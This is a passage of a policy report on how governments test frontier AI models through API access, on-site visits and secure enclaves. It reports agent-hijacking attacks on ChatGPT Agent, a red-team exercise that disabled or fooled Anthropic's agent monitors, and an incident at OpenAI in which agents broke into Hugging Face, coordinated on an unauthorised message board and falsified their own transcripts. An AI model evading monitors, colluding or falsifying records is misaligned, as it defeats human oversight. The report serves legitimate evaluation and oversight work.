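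The tested system also has to match the deployed one in more than its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, as Ticong notes, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks, so the results of a jailbreak test on one would not apply to the other.

Version hashes give the tester a record to hold the developer to. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The developer can give the tester the hash of the tested file and, later, the hash of the released one. But a tester who has no copy of the file cannot compute the hash or tell whether the server loaded that file. The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters, the hidden instructions that come before a user's text, or the settings for choosing tokens. The hash can also change when the model's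 behaviour barely does, for example when developers round weights to fewer digits to save memory, as they often do. Hashes are therefore most useful where someone could later inspect the developer's machines, because a false hash would then be evidence of deception.

Governments can also repeat the tests after release. CAISI's agreements cover assessment after deployment, and UK AISI has listed changes that could justify testing again, including major updates, new tools, longer inputs and a new fine-tuning service. Officials could also use an ordinary account that the developer does not know is theirs, which would make special treatment difficult. Because ordinary accounts have the filters on, the results could be compared fairly with those from the protected version tested earlier, but they would provide little evidence of whether the unprotected version was genuine.

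To test statistically whether two services run the same model, the tester sends both the same prompts many times and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose one model begins its reply to a question with "Yes" 50% of the time and the other 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 390 replies from each. If the rates are 50% and 55%, the tester needs nearly 1,600 from each. In practice a tester would combine results from many prompts, and would need far fewer queries if the developer provided token probabilities.

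These tests need a reliable baseline. Before release, the tester may have only earlier answers from the same service, which can reveal a change partway through testing but not a substitution made at the start. Answers can also differ for innocent reasons, such as new hidden instructions or different chips. Even if the answers match, the tester has checked only the prompts they tried and could miss a change that affects one narrow subject. A developer that recognises the government's account can also send the government's queries to a different model from the one everyone else uses. Keeping the tested version available after a newer one replaces it would help with several of these problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of stable access so that others can repeat the results.

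### Rare behaviour and the number of queries

If a behaviour appears with probability *p* in each query, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a behaviour that appears on average once in 10,000 queries, that chance is 26% with 3,000 queries and 95% with 30,000.

A tester who sends 3,000 queries without seeing the behavior they are looking for can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 responses. The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which would mean about 100 occurrences a day if users send a million similar queries daily.

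Rate limits determine how long testing takes. At ten queries a minute, 30,000 queries take 50 hours. At one a minute they take nearly 21 days, which is far more time than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agent runs are much longer than single queries, so testers do fewer of them. In an exercise of 122 runs, an action that a model takes in one run in 1,000 would have only about a 12% chance of appearing.

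The formula also assumes that every query has the same chance of producing the behaviour. Many failures depend on the situation, so evaluators can improve their odds by testing the situations where they expect trouble, though this does not help them find a hidden trigger that nobody thinks to try.

Developers can search for jailbreaks on a scale that outsiders probably cannot match through an API. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 AI chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different requests) of GPT-5.6. Officials can ask for the results, but would then be relying on the company's account of what it found.

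### How a token budget can hide ability

With agents, the length of each attempt can matter as much as the number of attempts. Evaluators usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of tokens. A low cap saves money and keeps the test within the rate limit, but it also stops some agents that would have succeeded with more tokens.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' hacking abilities. AISI ran broader experiments that summer, and its *More compute, more capability* reports scores at a range of budgets instead of one. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million.

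UK AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For models at the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that kept its old cap would underestimate both the latest model's abilities and the speed of progress.

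More computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A cap on computing is therefore a bigger problem for hacking tests than for most question-and-answer tests, where the number of samples matters more.

UK AISI has changed its practice, though this makes testing slower. For models from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview, AISI averaged five runs per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for easier hacking tasks and up to 50 million for harder ones. If an evaluator ran 78 tasks five times each and every run used 2.5 million tokens, the total would be just under a billion tokens, which would take about 16 hours at a rate limit of a million tokens a minute. At 50 million tokens per run, the total would be 19.5 billion, which would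 take nearly two weeks at the same rate limit.

The simplest remedy is a higher rate limit, which only the developer can grant. Evaluators can also use their existing allowance more carefully. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. AISI is also trying to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones and to find the smallest token budget that gives an informative result. A score that was still rising when the tokens ran out is best read as a minimum.

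### Testing safeguards as users will meet them

Query access is the right arrangement for testing a complete product. Someone using ChatGPT or Claude interacts with the model together with its filters, its tools, the website and the system that bans abusive accounts. Most of these other parts run on the developer's servers and would not come with a copy of the weights.

CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Testing the model alone would have missed them because they were in the software around it. CAISI had early access in July 2025, which helped it learn how the system was built, and it attacked the released version later. The vulnerabilities looked useless at first because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with an "agent hijacking" attack, which uses malicious instructions to take over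 what the agent does. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI's tests of the full system similarly found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Late in the testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI concluded that a real attacker would probably be banned before succeeding. That is plausible but untested, because OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers. An attacker might also spread the work over many accounts.

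Testers can deal with this by working in two rounds. In the first, they have access to prototypes and filter scores, and bans are switched off, so they find weaknesses quickly, including some that an outsider would struggle to discover. In the second, they can try the same attacks from ordinary accounts with every protection on, which gives a better idea of what a criminal could do. The second round is easy to repeat, and testers need to repeat it because OpenAI continues to test and change GPT-5.6's safeguards while the public is using it.

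Query access also suits unclassified tests that compare several companies' models. The evaluator can keep the same tasks, tools and scoring and change little more than the address the software calls. This is far easier than installing each company's model on government machines.

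## Working on the developer's premises

In an on-site evaluation, government staff work on the developer's premises and machines, so they can do more than query the model. They may read internal documents, look through records of how the company trained and used the model, and question the people who built it. They take away only what the developer has cleared.

No government has publicly documented its own staff testing a frontier model on the developer's premises. But private evaluators have done similar work inside AI companies, and governments have long placed inspectors in other industries.

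### What evaluators gain by going inside

Visiting evaluators typically need a badge, a company computer and an account on the internal network. The account matters more than being on site, because its permissions determine what they can open. EU rules allow the AI Office to ask for the same access that employees have. Employee-like access might cover training logs, incident reports and internal tools, but presumably not the weights, which a careful developer keeps from most of its own staff.

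Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) distinguishes external evaluators from embedded ones, who work inside the company. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, none of which is possible through an API. Leicht, who argues for a permanent outside presence in AI companies, thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before there is a finished model to test, such as how to set up a training run.

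Working on the developer's premises adds much less to a test of what a finished model can do. The model's answer to a chemistry question doesn't depend on where the tester types it, and a developer can offer helpful-only versions and fine-tuning remotely. Companies can also share some confidential information without hosting testers. For a risk report covering February and March 2026, the nonprofit METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR describes working from inside only one of the four companies.

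Anthropic uses software to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a researcher with access to internal systems played the part of a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The exercise took three weeks. A company would be unlikely to connect such software to the internet so that an outsider could attack it remotely.

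### Clean rooms and clean teams

Two competitors planning a merger have a problem much like that of a developer and its evaluators. Each wants to examine the other's prices and contracts, but neither should know them if the deal falls through. They often appoint a clean team, a small group that sees the raw figures and passes on only agreed summaries. The team may work in a clean room, a physical or virtual space where its members can read material but not take copies out.

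Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to adopt similar protections. For example, a company could share certain information on its premises with only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to show to any auditor.

Suppose eight government evaluators want to know whether a developer removed dangerous virology papers from its training data. Two of them sign the stricter agreement, read the data inventory in a clean room, and tell the other six only that the filter missed papers on a particular subject. The six can then write questions on that subject without learning how the filter works.

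The drawback is that the six, and everyone who reads the report, have to trust the two who read the inventory, because nobody else on the team can catch a misreading. Someone from the company also has to check the pair's notes before the notes leave the premises, so the company learns what the evaluators are pursuing. If both sides agreed in advance on what may leave, such as scores and yes-or-no answers, the check would be more mechanical and the company would learn less from it.

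METR (2026) already runs something close to a clean team in its own offices. Its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or see its answers. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Attacks on evaluators give developers a reason to keep their most sensitive material in their own buildings.

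### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed account of on-site work is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which had added one of them. They planned one two-day visit but made three visits.

| Visit | Material from OpenAI | Limit on analysis, tokens per minute | What the evaluators could conclude |
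|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 agent transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message-board records came late on the last day | 40 million | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | 180 million | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but from a minority of their activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | 400 million | A nearly complete account |

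OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the evaluators needed to know how much was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the unauthorised message board the agents had used to communicate, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the evaluators found the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. After the third visit, the evaluators could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

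This was a good way to check a company's evidence, since the evaluators could use one set of records to find gaps in another. It worked only because OpenAI let them return. On the third visit, they learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a report written after the first two days would have missed.

OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. The evaluators could request data but could not search the company's systems. They had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either. The evaluators' scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation worked. The transcripts were far too long for the three-person team to read, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR reported that these agents made errors that the team did not notice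 for some time.

The evaluators wrote part of a draft on OpenAI's premises. The morning after the first visit, OpenAI sent the draft and some supporting material to the evaluators' outside accounts. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased others.

### From short visits to permanent desks

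Some evaluators now have a longer-term place inside a developer. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that evaluation teams had mostly done limited work, often remotely, until September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised one team desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. He said the team could publish its key findings, including what access it did not receive, without editorial control.

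Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members use company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their published conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In practice, redaction can be hard to separate from a veto, because a conclusion is less persuasive without the evidence for it.

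Evaluators differ in who pays them. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access and tokens. It used about $400,000 of free credits in its six days at OpenAI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its embedded evaluators and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

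*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The arrangement is also weaker than having a government send examiners, because the companies will hire their own.

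### What inspectors in other industries have found

The closest precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and searched the company's source code for weaknesses. A British parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the centre but gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a leading role in senior appointments. It also created an oversight board, which published yearly reports from 2015.

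Huawei's funding does not seem to have led to favourable findings. In its 2019 report, the board gave only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment, and described serious defects in the company's software engineering. The government's control over appointments and publication probably mattered more than who paid the salaries. For an AI developer that wants to fund its own evaluators, the Huawei centre is a better model than a private contract because the company did not choose the people who judged its work or decide whether their findings were published.

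Even with access to Huawei's source code, the centre's staff could not confirm for years that it matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning code into a finished program did not give repeatable results. AI evaluators have a similar problem when the model they test may differ from the one on sale. This is easier to solve on the developer's premises than over an API, because evaluators can ask to compute the hash of the weights file on the server itself and watch an engineer load the file.

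Software companies have also let governments inspect source code in viewing centres. Microsoft has run such a programme since 2003, and its centres let officials examine code without taking a copy home. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian testing company review the code of a cyber-defence product that the Pentagon used. HPE said the review took place under supervision at one of its own sites and that no code left the premises, but a skilled reviewer could still have remembered a weakness in the code. An AI evaluator cannot memorise billions of weights but could easily remember a training method, so on-site work protects a developer's weights much better than its ideas.

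American bank regulators station teams of examiners inside the largest banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none sat in that office. AI evaluators could similarly miss important decisions if a developer seats them with its safety staff while the people running the training make those decisions.

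Physical presence may therefore be less important than people assume. Bennett makes this argument about the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, whom people often cite as a model for AI. He treats residence as one possible part of continuous supervision, along with extensive rights to information and expertise gained from sustained attention to one company. US rules give nuclear inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees and generally forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Evaluators who enter an AI company by invitation have no such rights unless they negotiate them, and the company can prepare for their visit.

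### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

People who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do. Regulators call this capture. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis and found examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. One supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks. So even a short visit, such as the three weeks METR's researcher spent at Anthropic, does not necessarily prevent capture.

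The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site, which would be far too long in AI, where a company may replace its leading model several times in a year. But rotation also means losing expertise. At OpenAI, the evaluators needed three visits to understand one incident, and a new team would have had to relearn how the records worked. Staggering terms so that perhaps a third of the team leaves every few months would reduce this loss. A government could also ask colleagues who never meet the developer's staff to review the evidence and challenge the resident team's conclusions.

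The prospect of a future job with the developer may also create a conflict of interest. US law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave government, from working for a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people moving from a developer to an auditor would have to wait too. This is sensible, but it would reduce the number of available testers, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

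Neither remedy addresses an evaluator's need to be invited back. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the OpenAI report, though it stands by its conclusions. Replacing the individuals would not help, because their successors would need the same invitation. An agreement guaranteeing future visits regardless of the last report's findings would reduce the pressure, and a legal right of entry would reduce it further.

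### The developer's tools and the government's secrets

A developer-issued laptop can record everything an evaluator does on it, including searches, notes and drafts. The developer also decides which files the evaluator's account can access, and the evaluator may not know that something is missing. Evaluators could keep their notes, scoring rules and results private on their own machines. The developer has good reason to object, since an unfamiliar computer on its internal network could leak secrets or let an attacker in.

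A reasonable compromise is for the evaluators to use their own machine, which the developer inspects on arrival and which connects only to the model. The machine could stay in a locked room until the test ends. This setup protects the scoring rules and the analysis but not the questions, which still go to the developer's servers.

Classified test items are harder to accommodate because officials cannot take them into an ordinary office. American defence contractors already handle such material at their own sites, in rooms that the government accredits, and an AI developer could build one too. These rooms have restricted entry and protection against eavesdropping, and they contain only approved computers.

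The model also has to run on approved computers, so the developer would have to install some in the room with a copy of the weights, or securely connect the room to approved computers elsewhere on its property. The engineers who maintain these computers would need security clearances, and the storage drives might never be able to return to ordinary use.

The weights would then stay on the developer's premises while the government kept its questions secret. The developer would see much less of the test than usual, since most of its staff could not read the transcripts or perhaps even the score. Accreditation also takes time, and the American testing window is at most 30 days, so the developer would have to build the room before it had a model for the government to test.

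## Secure enclaves and remote research environments

A secure enclave encrypts the memory used during a test and keeps the key from the machine's owner. A developer can then load its model weights, and a government can load its test items, without either being able to read the other's data. Two pilots have used this arrangement, one with stand-ins for the confidential data and one with a commercial Google model.

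### How a chip can hide data from the machine's owner

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the core of the operating system cannot access an enclave's memory. The debugging tools engineers use to watch a program run also do not work inside the enclave.

An enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing documents, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key that no software can read and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key, and anything left in memory becomes unreadable.

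Evaluators also need to know what software is running inside the enclave, because encryption does not protect the test items if that software sends them to the developer. They can check this through attestation. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. The evaluator compares these with the hashes of software they already trust and sends their data only if every one matches. The evaluator's request includes a fresh random number that the signed report must repeat, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

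A hash identifies a program but does not reveal what it does. Checking that requires open source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Huawei's software lacked a reproducible build.

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect one customer from a cloud company, but a government test also needs to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program, check that an enclave is running it, send in their balances and receive only the answer.

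An AI test is harder because the programs may be secret too. The developer's code for running the model can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code can reveal what the government is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The approved operations are basic steps, such as adding arrays of numbers, and none can send data over a network.

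### An enclave test, step by step

Suppose UK AISI wants to put 200 secret biology questions to an unreleased model. The test would run roughly like this:

1. Each side provides a mock version of what it holds. The developer might offer a small public model that accepts the same kind of input, and UK AISI might offer a few invented questions.
2. A UK AISI researcher writes the evaluation code and tries it on the mock versions. The researcher then submits it with rules on which inputs it may use, how it may run and what it may output.
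3. Staff on both sides read the code and the rules, and each side signs its approval. The enclave will not run code that lacks either signature.
4. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the software it expects.
5. The developer sends the weights and UK AISI sends the questions, each over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the approved code, which puts the questions to the model and collects the answers.
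7. The enclave releases the outputs that the rules allow to the people they name. Both sides might get a single score, or UK AISI alone might get the full answers.
8. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key.

In the 2026 design, both sides may upload their real material before or after they approve the code. Either side can host the enclave. The host usually pays for it and can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.

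An enclave could also let testers verify which weights the server has loaded, which they cannot do through an API. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, and signs a statement tying all of them to the score. The statement then goes into a public log. If the developer also served the released model from an enclave, customers could check that they were using the model that evaluators had tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 specialists, reports that proving which model version is running is feasible with current methods, and that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

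### What each side still has to trust

Neither side has to trust the other completely, but both have to trust several other things.

| Trusted party or part | Why it matters | What could go wrong | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It vouches for each chip and writes firmware that outsiders cannot inspect | Leaked or misused keys would let someone forge an attestation | Refuse chips with outdated firmware |
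| Host of the machine | It has physical control of the hardware | It could attack the chip or collude with the chip maker | Choose a host with no stake in the result |
| Attestation service | It checks the chip's signature for the two sides | It could approve the wrong software | Each side does the check itself |
| Approved code | It can read both sides' secrets | A bug or a hidden trick could release them | Keep the code short and have several people review it |

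Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would generally require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. A government can reasonably rule that out when it tests a company from its own country on chips from a third party. Ruling it out is less safe for a government that worries about what the chip maker's home country could order the chip maker to do.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on enclaves from different chipmakers makes the result more credible, because readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this also puts the model weights and test questions in several places, and breaching one enclave is enough to leak them.

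Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a program ran correctly without revealing the secret data it used, and they do not require trust in a chip maker. They have historically needed many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, though *AViD Workshop 2026* describes rapid progress. They would not replace an enclave here, because the developer would still run the model on its own machines and see the questions.

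### Remote research environments without the special hardware

In a remote research environment, the host keeps the model on ordinary computers and an outsider sends in code. The host reads the code, runs it, and checks the results before releasing them. National statistics offices have long let researchers analyse confidential records in a similar way. The outsider cannot take the weights away, but the host's administrators can read the outsider's code, test items and results.

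Secure enclaves and remote research environments are easy to confuse because they can share the same software and approval steps, but without an enclave those steps would protect only the host. Both enclave pilots used PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined that manages mock assets and code approval.

The practical effect depends on who hosts the environment. If the developer hosts it, the government's questions are as exposed as they are over an API, although the government may be able to run deeper tests. The NDIF service described earlier shows that a host can let outsiders run experiments on the internals of large open models. If the government hosts it, the developer has in effect handed over its weights.

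A developer-hosted environment is probably good enough when the questions are not secret, for example when researchers study a model's internals using published prompts. It needs no particular chip and can handle a model of any size the host can run.

### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI rehearsed an enclave test without risking any real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with publicly downloadable weights, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's confidential tests.

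Anthropic and UK AISI each set up a small group of servers to hold its material and mock versions of it. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first AI chip to support this kind of protection. Microsoft and NVIDIA services checked the attestation. The organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection before the machines could communicate.

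The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent almost all of the remaining time preparing and approving a computation on five rows of data. They also found the process too technical, and some wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure connection.

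A bigger test would not necessarily take longer to approve, because code that handles five questions can also handle 5,000. But reviewers would presumably read the code much more carefully if a mistake could leak a proprietary model. The pilot also let the outside researcher see the model's full architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would not accept it for a model whose design is secret.

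### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first enclave test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the test as an addition to the contracts and no-logging promises that had protected outside evaluators' prompts until then. Trask and colleagues wanted more than promises because leaks can be accidental. They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

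The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. Google's description of it as "frontier-class" is generous, but its weights are a trade secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an AI auditing nonprofit, tested it first. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff then judged.

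Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
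| Evaluator | UK AISI | AVERI, then Singapore's AI safety institute |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test items | Five rows of public data | Unreleased prompts |
| Hardware | AMD processor and NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Attestation checked by | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Developer's code | Fully visible | Partly hidden and not fully checked |
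| Published timing | 28 minutes 3 seconds in all | None |

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Gemini's code depends on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody could fully inspect the code or fully check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same hashes because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation reports.

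These weaknesses matter more in combination. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts, and it had supplied unchecked code that ran alongside them. The set-up probably gave good protection against an accidental leak into Google's training data, but its protection against deliberate cheating by Google was considerably weaker.

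Everything published about the pilot comes from organisations that took part, and OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early funders. The technical report gives no scores, prompt counts or running times. It is good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and security staff can agree to such a test, but little help in judging how much the evaluators learned about the model.

The US government has started to look into the same technology. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) describes a research agreement to develop ways of testing AI when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons such as commercial secrecy, data protection or national security. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, and the results will inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement does not name a developer or model, and its examples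 of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity, so it does not commit anyone to an enclave test of a frontier model.

### Speed, and models spread over many chips

Both pilot reports put the loss of speed at less than 5%, but neither pilot measured it, and the figure comes from NVIDIA's own 2023 material. Later measurements broadly support it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured software lost about 1–3% of its speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they report the unfavourable figure too.

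Some of this overhead comes from data transfers between the main processor and the AI chip. The overhead matters less when the model handles many prompts at once, which is how an evaluator would normally run a long list of questions. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which used the same type of hardware as the Google pilot, also cites earlier work that found these transfers to be an important source of delay.

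Enclaves that cannot use an AI chip run models far more slowly. Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, where it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They also had to compress the model, a small version of Llama 3.1, to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the AI chip. A government that tested a compressed model so that it could use an enclave could underestimate what the uncompressed model can do.

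Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed. The H100 in the Google pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for them. A model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 H100s to hold the weights alone, plus more memory to process text.

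According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer who wanted to protect several H100-generation chips together had to take over the whole group attached to a machine. NVIDIA's newer B300 system is more flexible and can seal groups of one, two, four or eight chips. The largest models may need connections between separate machines, which the paper leaves to future work. Spreading a model over many chips also creates new ways for information to leak. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of the system.

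Google already runs its latest Gemini models in a protected service called Private AI Compute, so large models can evidently run in some kind of isolated environment. The service uses Google's own chips. An outside auditor has checked the design, but Google describes deeper independent verification as a future step. An evaluator using the service would have to trust Google as the chip maker, developer and host.

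### Agents that need a network

Both pilots sent prompts to a model and collected its answers, and neither tested an agent. Enclaves are poorly suited to testing agents because the software in an enclave has most of its network connections removed, while an agent may exchange thousands of messages with its environment.

The agent environment could go inside the enclave. This keeps everything secret, but a realistic hacking test may need a whole simulated network, and both sides would have to approve far more code. Alternatively, the enclave could have one encrypted connection to an agent environment on government machines. A copy of a classified network could then stay where it is. The developer could not read the traffic, but it would have to allow a steady flow of output that it could not check. A test with open internet access, like the one UK AISI ran in July 2026, would be even harder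 to run from a sealed enclave.

The rules on output also need to change for tests of agents. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would reveal only a test's final result to each side. That is enough when the test is a list of questions, but evaluators testing an agent also need its transcripts, and someone has to watch a dangerous run as it happens. If the developer cannot see the run, that person has to work for the government.

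Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because a model that altered its own weights or test environment would change the enclave's hash and stop the run. This seems optimistic, because the chip records hashes when software loads. They warn in the same report that an administrator who could log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after it had passed the check. Catching a model that did the same would require software that keeps checking throughout the run, which neither pilot tried.

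### White-box tests and what their outputs reveal

An enclave could suit fine-tuning on solved examples of the test task, because the government would not have to show the developer the answers. The code could train the model, run the test and release only the new score. Schnabl and colleagues say their design could support fine-tuning, but neither pilot attempted it, and training takes much more memory than answering questions.

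Methods that read a model's internals are riskier for the developer because they usually output many numbers, some of which could help someone reconstruct the model. The approved list of operations stops hidden code from opening its own network connection, but it does not screen the contents of permitted results, so it does not prevent this information from leaving in those results.

A cap on output size protects a model's weights fairly well. UK AISI allows up to 50 million tokens for a hard agent task, which is about 200 megabytes of text at four characters a token. Even if all of that text encoded stolen weights, extracting one terabyte would take about 5,000 such runs. A cap does much less to protect the model's design, since the number of layers or a training setting fits on one line.

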